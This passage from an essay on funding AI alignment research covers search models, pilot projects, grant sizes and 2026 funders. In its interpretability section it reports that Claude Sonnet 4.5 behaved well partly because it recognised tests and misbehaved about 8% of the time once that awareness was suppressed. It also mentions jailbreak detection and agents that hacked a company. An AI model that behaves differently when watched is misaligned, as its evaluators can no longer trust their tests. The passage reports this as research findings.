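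Equal skill also means that a newcomer who starts at a random point does as well as an expert would. In alignment, newcomers usually start close to their mentor's project. Even a physicist who enters through an interpretability mentor would count as a newcomer from inside the field in Sakamoto's model, because the model classifies newcomers by their starting project. Programmes like MATS therefore resemble the case where equal shares beat a lottery. UK AISI's attempt to bring experts straight to the questions in their own discipline is closer to the case where equal shares and a lottery do about equally well.

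A funder can't give every alignment researcher an equal share, but it could get a similar effect by paying a few people on small agendas a steady salary that doesn't depend on early results. To find directions nobody is working on yet, it could copy triage by setting aside money for sound proposals unlike any it has funded before and choosing among them by lottery. The model gives little guidance on how much to set aside, because Avin tried only an even split.

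## Pilot projects, stopping rules and deadlines

A funder who pays for exploration still has to decide how much to spend on a new direction before backing it fully or giving it up. Mathematicians study this kind of choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates. Each pull can win money and also gives the gambler information about that machine, so the machine with the best record so far isn't always the best one to play next.

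### The Gittins index

Suppose an established method works half the time. A new method has a 25% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise it never works. Someone with one trial left should use the established method, but someone with ten left should try the new one first. If it works, it will work in the other nine trials too, and if it fails, they can return to the established method having used only one trial. This plan produces 5.9 successes on average, compared with 5 from using the established method throughout.

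The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, gives each option a score that takes account of what can be learned from trying it. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that the idea is to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The new method's score is how high the established method's known success rate would have to be before the new method stopped being worth a try. With T trials left, that rate is T/(T + 3).

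| Trials left | Known success rate that makes the new method not worth trying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 91% |

The new method's average success rate is 25% in every row. The rest of its score comes from the option to continue after a success and switch after a failure, and this option is worth less as the deadline approaches.

Always choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible plan if later rewards lose value at a constant rate and a trial of one option teaches nothing about the others. A fixed deadline doesn't meet the first condition, so scores like those in the table are only a guide when there are several new methods to choose from.

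### Weitzman's boxes

In a bandit problem, every success adds to the total reward. If one sound agenda could solve most of the alignment problem, the search is closer to the one in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). In that model, a searcher chooses among closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays for each box opened, and keeps only the best prize at the end.

In Scully and Terenin's example, the searcher already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. The safer box has a 50% chance of holding 14, the riskier one has a 20% chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty. A searcher who could open only one should choose the safer box, which adds 1 on average after costs, compared with 0.6 for the riskier one. But a searcher who can open both should start with the riskier box, which gives an average of 11.4 after costs, compared with 11.3 for starting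 with the safer one. Finding 18 ends the search, and if the riskier box is empty, the searcher can still open the safer one.

Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price, the certain prize that would make the searcher indifferent to opening it. The searcher opens the box with the highest price first and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the price of every closed box. For a box that holds either one prize or nothing,

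reservation price = prize − cost / chance of the prize

This is 14 − 1/0.5 = 12 for the safer box and 18 − 1/0.2 = 13 for the riskier one. How bad the poor outcomes are doesn't affect a box's place in the order, because the searcher never has to accept them.

The rule favours long shots only if they could achieve more than the alternatives. If every box might hold the same prize, the rule is to start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Someone who thinks several agendas could each solve alignment completely should therefore start with the agendas most likely to succeed per dollar. But if they think most agendas could only reduce the risk a little, while one unlikely agenda could remove it, they have a reason to test the unlikely one early.

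A deadline can reverse the order in which projects should be tried. Weitzman imagines a company choosing between two new technologies. One costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240. At an interest rate of 10% per period, a company with time for both should start with the risky one, though this raises the average net value only from 55.9 to 56.3. If the company has time for only one, the safe technology is worth 55.5 and the risky one 19.7. A 2% chance of having to stop after the first project would therefore make the safe one the better start.

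Weitzman also assumes that opening a box reveals its prize and teaches the searcher nothing about other boxes. Neither assumption is true of alignment agendas. When the contents of boxes are related, Weitzman thinks it is probably better to open one that also gives information about others. Beth Barnes's experiments with debate gave information about other agendas, if Irving is right that other forms of scalable oversight have the same problem as debate.

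### Twenty pilots or six programmes

Funders can also test a direction with a pilot before paying for a full programme. Suppose a funder has 60 units of money, each possible direction has a 5% chance of being good, a full programme costs 10 units and a pilot costs 1. If the funder chooses six full programmes without running pilots, an average of 0.3 will be good.

The funder could instead run 20 pilots and spend the other 40 units on four programmes. Suppose 70% of good directions and 20% of bad ones pass their pilots. On average, one of the 20 directions is good, so 0.7 good directions and 3.8 bad ones pass. The chance that a direction that passes is good is therefore 0.7/4.5, or about 16%. Four programmes chosen from those that pass will include about 0.62 good ones on average.

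This assumes that at least four directions pass, but about 31% of the time fewer do. If the funder fills the empty places with untested directions, the average falls to 0.57, which is still nearly twice as good as choosing blindly. Running more pilots helps only up to a point, because pilots use up money that could fund programmes.

| Pilots | Full programmes | Good programmes on average |
|---|---|---|
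| 0 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.46 |

The pilot doesn't have to be very accurate. Four programmes are as good as six blind ones if each has a 7.5% chance of being good instead of 5%. By Bayes' rule, a pass must then be

(0.075 / 0.925) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 1.5

times as likely for a good direction as for a bad one. In the example it is 3.5 times as likely. A pilot that passed 70% of good directions and 45% of bad ones would just about break even. Review scores as weak as those in the heart institute study would fall short, at about 1.1. If automation halved the cost of a pilot, the funder could afford a fifth programme and the break-even figure would fall to 1.2.

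Pilots also take time. If they delay the full programmes by a year, their advantage disappears only when the delay makes nearly half of the programmes that would have met the deadline miss it. A funder who is fairly sure that superintelligence will arrive in three years, and whose programmes take three years, should skip the pilots. A funder who thinks superintelligence could easily take ten years should run them.

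### The comparison with poker

Some people in AI safety think interim results mean very little. They compare the work to poker, where a strong professional's advantage over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill until the two have played roughly 100,000 hands. They argue that AI safety is even harder to judge because humanity gets only one try and has no reliable measure of how it is doing. They conclude that nobody can tell when to change direction, so funders should spread their money over many bets, including strange ones, and commit to them for long periods, as venture capital funds do.

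The pilot example shows that this conclusion needs a stronger premise, because interim results can be weak evidence and still be worth paying for. In the example, 84% of the directions that pass are bad, yet the pilots nearly double the number of good programmes. The pilots would waste money only if a good direction were less than 1.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one.

A pilot can test a much narrower question than whether AI will go well, such as whether a new method detects lies better than a simple one. Researchers can repeat the experiment until luck averages out, which makes the results more informative than a single poker hand. Venture capital investors may commit to a fund for ten years, but the fund's support for each company is conditional, because it usually pays in stages and can refuse to pay for the next stage.

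The argument is more convincing about measures that point the wrong way. During the Vietnam War, American officials tracked casualty figures and kill ratios, which improved while the United States was losing. A pilot could mislead a funder in the same way. In the earlier example based on Wentworth's argument, 20% of people working on a hard problem and 80% of people working on an easy one got results within a year. If only the hard directions are good and the pilot passes anyone with results, the four programmes would include about 0.05 good ones on average, a sixth as many as the funder would get by choosing at random.

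A funder planning a pilot should first ask whether a good research direction would be more likely to pass it than a bad one. This is probably true of a pilot that compares a training method with existing methods on current models. But a mathematical theory that needs five years of work may have no results after one year, even if it is good. A pilot for that kind of work could test whether the researcher can explain exactly what makes the problem hard.

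### Funders that tolerate early failure

The best evidence for patience comes from American biology. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he didn't have strong results in time. The project worked within four years, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

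One success is weak evidence about how funders should behave, since nobody tells this story about the people whose gambles failed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, systematically compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI supports people instead of particular projects, usually for five years at a time, and encourages them to take risks. The prizewinners relied on ordinary grants, mostly from the NIH, with shorter terms and fixed aims. The team gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

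HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers and nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. They moved to newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones. The rise in both successes and failures fits with scientists taking bigger risks, and would be harder to explain if HHMI had just picked people who were about to do well.

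But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its reviewers may have picked people who were about to try something new. HHMI also gave them generous budgets. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones, so some of the benefit may come from money rather than patience. Haining Wang calls the study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. That is probably right, though there is little other evidence to compare it with.

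The study doesn't support commitment without any checks, because HHMI ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's achievements made no clear difference to the first decision but a large difference to the second. This fits a theory by Manso, a co-author, that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. People who would lose their jobs if their first attempt failed have good reason to choose something safe.

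A funder can still use pilots, even though more than three-quarters of those in the example fail, by ending failed projects and continuing to pay the researchers. HHMI scientists could move their money to another idea as soon as the first one disappointed them, and those who lost their appointments received two more years of support while they looked for other funding. On those terms, Wentworth's imaginary researcher Alice could have tried another approach to the same problem.

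However, the HHMI scientists' output was about the same as the comparison group's for the first three years and was higher only after four or five. If superintelligence arrives in two or three years, which Irving thinks most likely, a programme like HHMI's would do little for alignment before then.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained why it was cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders after spending much of the previous year on them. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using.

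Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on requests from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). They expected a detector based on a few clear concepts to generalize better to the new requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's internal numbers directly.

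The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar requests, with an area under the curve of 0.999. Detectors using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's numbers than on the originals, so the autoencoder was losing useful information.

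The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating the two kinds of request was one that responded to question marks, and it worked only because all the questions were in the harmless examples. The team fixed the data before the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder's discovery, which made the test slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

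Smith and colleagues say that they would not have changed direction because of this result alone. Other researchers had found similar problems when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information. In a parallel project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several of the technique's apparent successes. They recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they compared them with a strong alternative, so the technique would have passed a pilot that lacked this comparison.

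The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to that research if someone solved some of the technique's main problems or the team found an especially promising approach. The team had an obvious interest in a positive result, which makes its account more believable.

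### Whether the test was fair

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might have failed. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they rely on only a few concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect they would. He thought the result should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general more than of sparse autoencoders. Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the test, so a feature could describe the model correctly and still be a poor detector.

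One of the DeepMind authors replied that a useful tool should be able to find something like harmful intent. The author would have accepted a sparse autoencoder that did slightly worse than the probe, but the gap was large. The author also argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they do better.

A failure is evidence against a direction only if a good direction would have been less likely to fail than a bad one. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that sparse autoencoders are a good direction, and uses tests as accurate as the pilot in the example. One failure should lower that to 27%, and three unrelated failures to 5%. If Marks is right, this test was less accurate than the pilot. The failures were also related, because several involved similar detection tasks and two members of the DeepMind team also worked on Kantamneni's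 paper. The evidence was good enough for one team to move most of its effort elsewhere, particularly as other groups were continuing the work, but it would not have justified everyone stopping.

Marks thinks interpretability is more useful when researchers can't collect examples that isolate the thing they want to change. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They used sparse autoencoder features to stop it using gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the success less impressive.

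### Stopping after two weeks

The team drew wider lessons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later in 2025. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders could reproduce a model's internal numbers with only a few features, but it had no way to tell how much accuracy would be enough. It now wants projects to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a safety goal. It advises exploratory projects to aim for early signs of promise within two weeks. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task can extend the period once and should discuss the decision with somebody outside the project.

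Nanda's (2025) talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* used an example from Anthropic. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in its tests, partly because the model could tell that they were tests. Researchers made the model less aware that it was being tested by subtracting a pattern from its internal activations, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

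One reason the team gives for its rule is that it thinks AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do) could plausibly arrive within two to five years. The team would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can test.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that work on measurable tasks will crowd out attempts to understand models. Other critics add that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful. Defenders reply that most progress comes from small improvements, and that several partial methods could greatly reduce the risk from AI.

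Two weeks is probably long enough for many experiments that test a simple method on an existing model, but it is too short for some good exploratory work, even within interpretability. The DeepMind team describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in which researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character is. They eventually found an internal pattern that corresponded to it, which suggested ways to make models harder to jailbreak. Lindsey's group has early access to new models, so its researchers are more likely than most to find something interesting if they keep looking. A funder could likewise allow more time for directions where good ideas take longer to show results, provided everyone agrees on the length before work starts.

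## Few large grants or many small ones

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one alignment organisation, Resolution. UK AISI's Alignment Project had a fund about a fifth as large and chose 60 projects. Which approach achieves more per dollar depends largely on how results grow with grant size.

### What general science shows

Researchers usually describe the relationship between money and results with a power law:

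impact = a × funding^b

If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its results, so one large grant achieves as much as two grants half its size. If b is below 1, returns diminish, and splitting a grant between two equally good researchers multiplies the total by 2^(1 − b), a gain of 23% when b is 0.7. If b is above 1, the single large grant achieves more.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) estimated b for 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. Their estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1.14, depending on the field and the measure of impact, and none was clearly above 1. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper from one researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best paper from two researchers with average grants. Backing two researchers gave a better chance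 of a highly cited paper because researchers differ so much for reasons unrelated to funding.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) found even lower values of b, from 0.08 to 0.32, among 12,720 researchers in Québec. These estimates are sensitive to outliers. When the team removed 60 outliers from the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers, b for the number of highly cited papers rose from 0.24 to 1.22, which would favour large grants.

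Most other studies also find diminishing returns. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of grant size and performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought no improvement, worse results, or smaller gains above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants did better but didn't check whether the benefit levelled off. The threshold varied widely. At one US health institute, output per laboratory fell once funding passed about $750,000 a year, while at another, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million. Very small grants also did badly.

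Wahls (2018) argues in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* that an extra dollar of NIH money adds the most when a researcher has about $400,000 a year. At $200,000 or $800,000, it adds 25% to 40% as much. Wahls wants the NIH to give each researcher it funds between $200,000 and $800,000, which would free enough money to fund about 10,500 more.

On these figures, the best size for a grant is larger than $400,000, the point where an extra dollar adds the most. Results per dollar keep improving until an extra dollar adds less than the earlier dollars did on average. If an extra dollar adds a third as much at $200,000 and $800,000 as it does at $400,000, and the curve has the same shape on both sides on a log scale, the best size is about $650,000.

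### What a grant adds

These studies mostly compare researchers who have different grants, so they can't show how much of the work would have happened anyway. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, analysed 182,810 grants in medicine and the life sciences and counted how often researchers' papers included terms that were quickly becoming more common. Researchers with larger grants used more of these terms, but grants of less than 5 million yen a year were associated with the most terms per yen. The calculation credits a grant with every such term in the researcher's papers over the next six years, so a tiny grant to a productive researcher would score very well per yen even if it had little effect on the work.

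A similar problem affects one of the best-known arguments for small grants. Wahls reports that a researcher's first major NIH grant produces about five papers, while a third grant of the same size produces about one more. But according to the literature review in *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), Jacob and Lefgren found that NIH grants led to about one additional paper over five years. If researchers would have published four of those five papers anyway, a first grant adds no more than a third one.

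Salaries are another reason not to apply these results directly to alignment. The Japanese grants do not pay the lead researcher's salary, and the Canadian grants pay for things like students and supplies. Suppose a university spends $100,000 a year on a professor, and output is exactly proportional to total spending. Raising the professor's grant from $30,000 to $60,000 increases total spending from $130,000 to $160,000, so output rises by 23%. Estimating b from the grant alone would give 0.3, which would seem to favor smaller grants. But a funder that also had to pay salaries would gain nothing by splitting its money among more people. Alignment funders often do pay salaries, so they should expect less benefit from small grants than these studies suggest.

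### When concentration wins

Large grants do better when an organisation must pay high fixed costs before it can do any research. Aagaard and colleagues list other arguments for concentrating funding, including critical mass, shared equipment and less administration. Applying for money also takes time. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates that with more guaranteed funding, researchers would spend about 25% more time on research in total.

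Suppose each organisation has a fixed cost f, and its results grow as the rest of its budget to the power b. The budget that produces the most per dollar is then

best budget = f / (1 − b)

| Fixed cost | Best budget if b = 0.5 | If b = 0.7 | If b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.7 million | $5 million |
| $5 million | $10 million | $17 million | $50 million |
| $50 million | $100 million | $167 million | $500 million |

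Theory can usually do well on small grants, because a theorist who needs only a salary and a laptop has low fixed costs. Expensive computing favours large grants when an experiment has a minimum size. If testing a method on a large model costs $5 million, ten groups with $500,000 each can't run the test unless they share the work. Without such a minimum, small grants can also pay for computing, because researchers can rent it by the hour.

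Larger research groups don't seem to make each member more productive. *Research groups* reports that most analyses find that the number of papers per member either has no relation to group size or falls as groups grow. A funder who wants to create a large organisation should therefore be able to name a cost that its members will share or an experiment that smaller groups couldn't run.

### AI safety funding in 2026

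AI safety funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expects the year's total to exceed $1 billion. An outside estimate for 2025, based on its public grants, is higher, at about $400 million, probably because it counts a different set of grants.

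The table shows outside estimates for the main philanthropic funders, made around the middle of 2026.

| Funder | Description | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
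| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | Platform for regranting and public fundraising | $6 million | $6 million |

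Some of these figures are little more than guesses. The Longview figure is double what it gave in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes will go to AI safety. Some money is counted twice, because funders also give to each other's programmes. The figures also cover much more than technical alignment. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

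If the estimates are roughly right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total in the table will fall from about 74% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, even as its grants get larger. In 2025 its public grants averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's averaged about $26,000. Manifund made slightly more grants with 1.5% as much money.

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. To spend $1 billion in grants of $1.8 million each, it would have to make about 560 grants, compared with 226 in 2025. JulianHazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's larger grants may therefore reflect a shortage of grantmakers as well as a belief that large organisations do better research.

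### One organisation or sixty projects

Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far, six weeks after first talking with the founders. It guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start. The grant will pay for researchers in several areas, at salaries that are high for a nonprofit, and for computing, though not for training large models.

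Holding back a third of the money protects the funder if Resolution can't grow as planned. But the conditions for releasing it concern only hiring and computing needs, so Resolution could meet them even if its research was going badly. The grant would be more like a pilot followed by a full programme if some of the money also depended on an outside review of what Resolution had learned, including any obstacles it had found.

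The UK AI Security Institute held a competition for grants, which drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then had expert reviewers and a moderation board choose the winners. About 7% of the original applicants won a grant, compared with 59% of those who wrote full proposals. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists who are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

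The fund grew from £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million when the institute announced the winners in February 2026. This includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average grant was £450,000 if the first round used the whole fund, but it was probably less because the institute planned a second round. At $1.30 to the pound, Resolution's grant could pay for more than 250 projects at £450,000 each.

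Suppose Resolution has a 30% chance of a major advance, and the funder could instead give $16 million each to ten equally able organisations whose chances are independent. If an organisation's chance of success grows as its budget to the power 0.7, each small one has a 6% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. But if each organisation also has a fixed cost of $10 million, each small one has only about a 3% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 27%, slightly below Resolution's 30%.

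So the case for Resolution depends on its shared costs being large, on its researchers helping each other, or on there not being ten other groups of similar quality. A shortage of such groups is quite plausible. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said the organisation had been surprised by how few excellent projects it found that were ready for funding. Resolution also plans to pursue several agendas, so the grant is less concentrated than it looks. But those agendas all depend on the same leaders, and a bad decision about hiring or priorities could damage them all.

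The Alignment Project's competition took about seven months from launch to the first awards, which is a long time if superintelligence may be two or three years away. Its reviewers had to compare proposals from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and reviewers often disagree even within one field. But a funder that gives most of its money to large organisations still needs something like this competition to reach people who will never work at one.

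### Manifund's 53-fold return

Regranting means giving individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement. Manifund has run such a programme for AI safety since 2023. Thirteen people gave away $2 million between them in 2025.

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, an organisation that studied how a model's internal structure develops during training. In August 2023, four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first money for research. Timaeus later became part of Resolution, and Manifund claims that its original stake would have grown 53-fold if Timaeus had been a company. The calculation is:

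1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its donors in 2023.
2. Manifund gives Timaeus 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant, which is $32 million.
3. $32 million divided by $599,700 is about 53.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had cost so far.

The 20% is Manifund's own guess, which it calls conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right figure is below about 14%, the grant no longer covers the cost of the whole programme.

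The comparison with a company also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself to donors each year, but when a company sells new shares, earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 51% of their original stake.

| Version of the calculation | Growth | Value of the $143,000 |
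|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Counting only Resolution's guaranteed $108 million | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| Giving Timaeus 10% of the credit | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Including dilution | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| All three changes | 9 times | $1.3 million |

Any one of these changes brings the value below the programme's $5.2 million cost, though even a ninefold return would be excellent for a single grant.

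Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out. This matters less for judging the programme's past return, because the $5.2 million includes the money spent on failures, but it matters a lot for judging whether regrantors are skilled. If one early project in fifty later becomes part of something that attracts an enormous grant, somebody who funded fifty projects at random would have a 64% chance of backing at least one such project.

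The biggest problem is that the calculation treats a later funder's decision as a success, even though Coefficient Giving's $160 million is a cost and not a reduction in risk. If Resolution spends it all and learns nothing useful, Manifund's return will still be 53-fold. An early grant may also have helped Timaeus attract later money by making it look promising. The later money would then reflect cumulative advantage and wouldn't be evidence of good research.

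Timaeus might have found money without Manifund, too, since SFF gave it $455,000 a few months later. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, says Manifund's money let the team start months earlier. That is a more modest claim than a 53-fold return, but more believable, and paying for an earlier start could still be a good use of $143,000.

Some other grants support the claim that regrantors notice opportunities large funders miss. One paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested one of Anthropic's models for signs relevant to its welfare. Manifund also picked this example in hindsight, so it shows that a small grant can lead to such results, but not how often that happens.

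To test its regrantors properly, Manifund could have outside experts rate the results of all its grants without knowing who funded them or how much money they later attracted. It could also compare the funded projects with ones that regrantors seriously considered but rejected. Such a test would be easier for Manifund than for most funders because its grants are public.

### More organisations and more grantmakers

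The case for more organisations used to rest on a surplus of people. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many people who could contribute as there were places for them, and argued that existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to hire them. He proposed giving each group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 for a year. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, because its members would have learned something and many couldn't have worked on AI safety otherwise. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research, and he admitted that his position made him biased and that his estimate had no solid method behind it.

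One reply is that AI safety lacks mentors and good agendas, not organisations. Hobbhahn answers that people become mentors and research leaders by trying, and that a new group can begin by repeating or extending existing work. Another reply is that a few exceptional people will do most of the valuable research, so it doesn't matter if the rest can't find jobs. But funders can't reliably identify those people in advance, and even exceptional researchers need colleagues.

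In 2023 Hobbhahn thought money was scarce, but Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has started *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Founders may now be harder to find than money, and a new organisation that hires an experienced researcher may just take that person from another one. Small starter grants make most sense for people who would otherwise work outside the field.

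The argument for more grantmakers is similar. Every grantmaker knows only some people and subjects, so Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible when professionals are as busy as those at Coefficient Giving. Regranting can also help a funder find good grantmakers cheaply, because the funder can start people with small budgets and increase them if the grants go well.

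Part-time grantmakers who decide alone are also more likely to favour their friends or miss warning signs. A bad grant can waste money or speed up AI development. Hobbhahn mentions that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large early grant, and that OpenAI then became one of the main companies developing more powerful AI. He thinks funders can manage this risk by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety and agendas that do little to advance AI capabilities. A sensible compromise is to let regrantors make small grants quickly, but require them to declare personal connections and have somebody else check any grant that could speed up AI development.

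Large funders may not provide much more oversight than this. Coefficient Giving's typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million to help him start an institute.

Some people want to go further and have large funders repay whoever backed a successful project first. A small funder who spent $50,000 on a project would get the money back if the project later won a $500,000 grant. This would encourage small funders to act quickly instead of waiting for somebody else to pay. But it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving will fund, when the main reason to have independent grantmakers is that they might choose differently.

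### Donors who depend on AI companies

Many AI safety funders could lose money at the same time because much of their wealth depends on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, though they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Coefficient Giving has its own AI investments and has promised future proceeds to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund hopes AI company employees will fund some of its regranting.

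If five funders each had an independent 10% chance of losing most of their money, the chance of all five losing it would be 1 in 100,000. If they all depended on the same share prices, that chance could be nearly 1 in 10. Having more funders therefore protects alignment research from one grantmaker's bad judgement but not from a stock market crash.

Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one person reports that Claude estimated 10% and says they would have guessed higher. Neither guess deserves much weight. Another person suggests that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had slowed. That would be true of some crashes, but if Anthropic collapsed because a government shut it down in favour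 of a rival, the danger would remain while much of the safety money disappeared.

Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' own valuations. Donors with AI shares may sincerely want strict scrutiny, but they have a financial reason to prefer research that helps AI companies sell products over research that supports stopping them.

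Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but the listing has not yet brought alignment researchers a flood of money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three main sources of future donations:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but the company hasn't said when it will give the money away.
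- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by one estimate, which Anthropic will match with roughly $53 billion more. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. They can change their minds, and some of their shares may stay locked up until November 2027.

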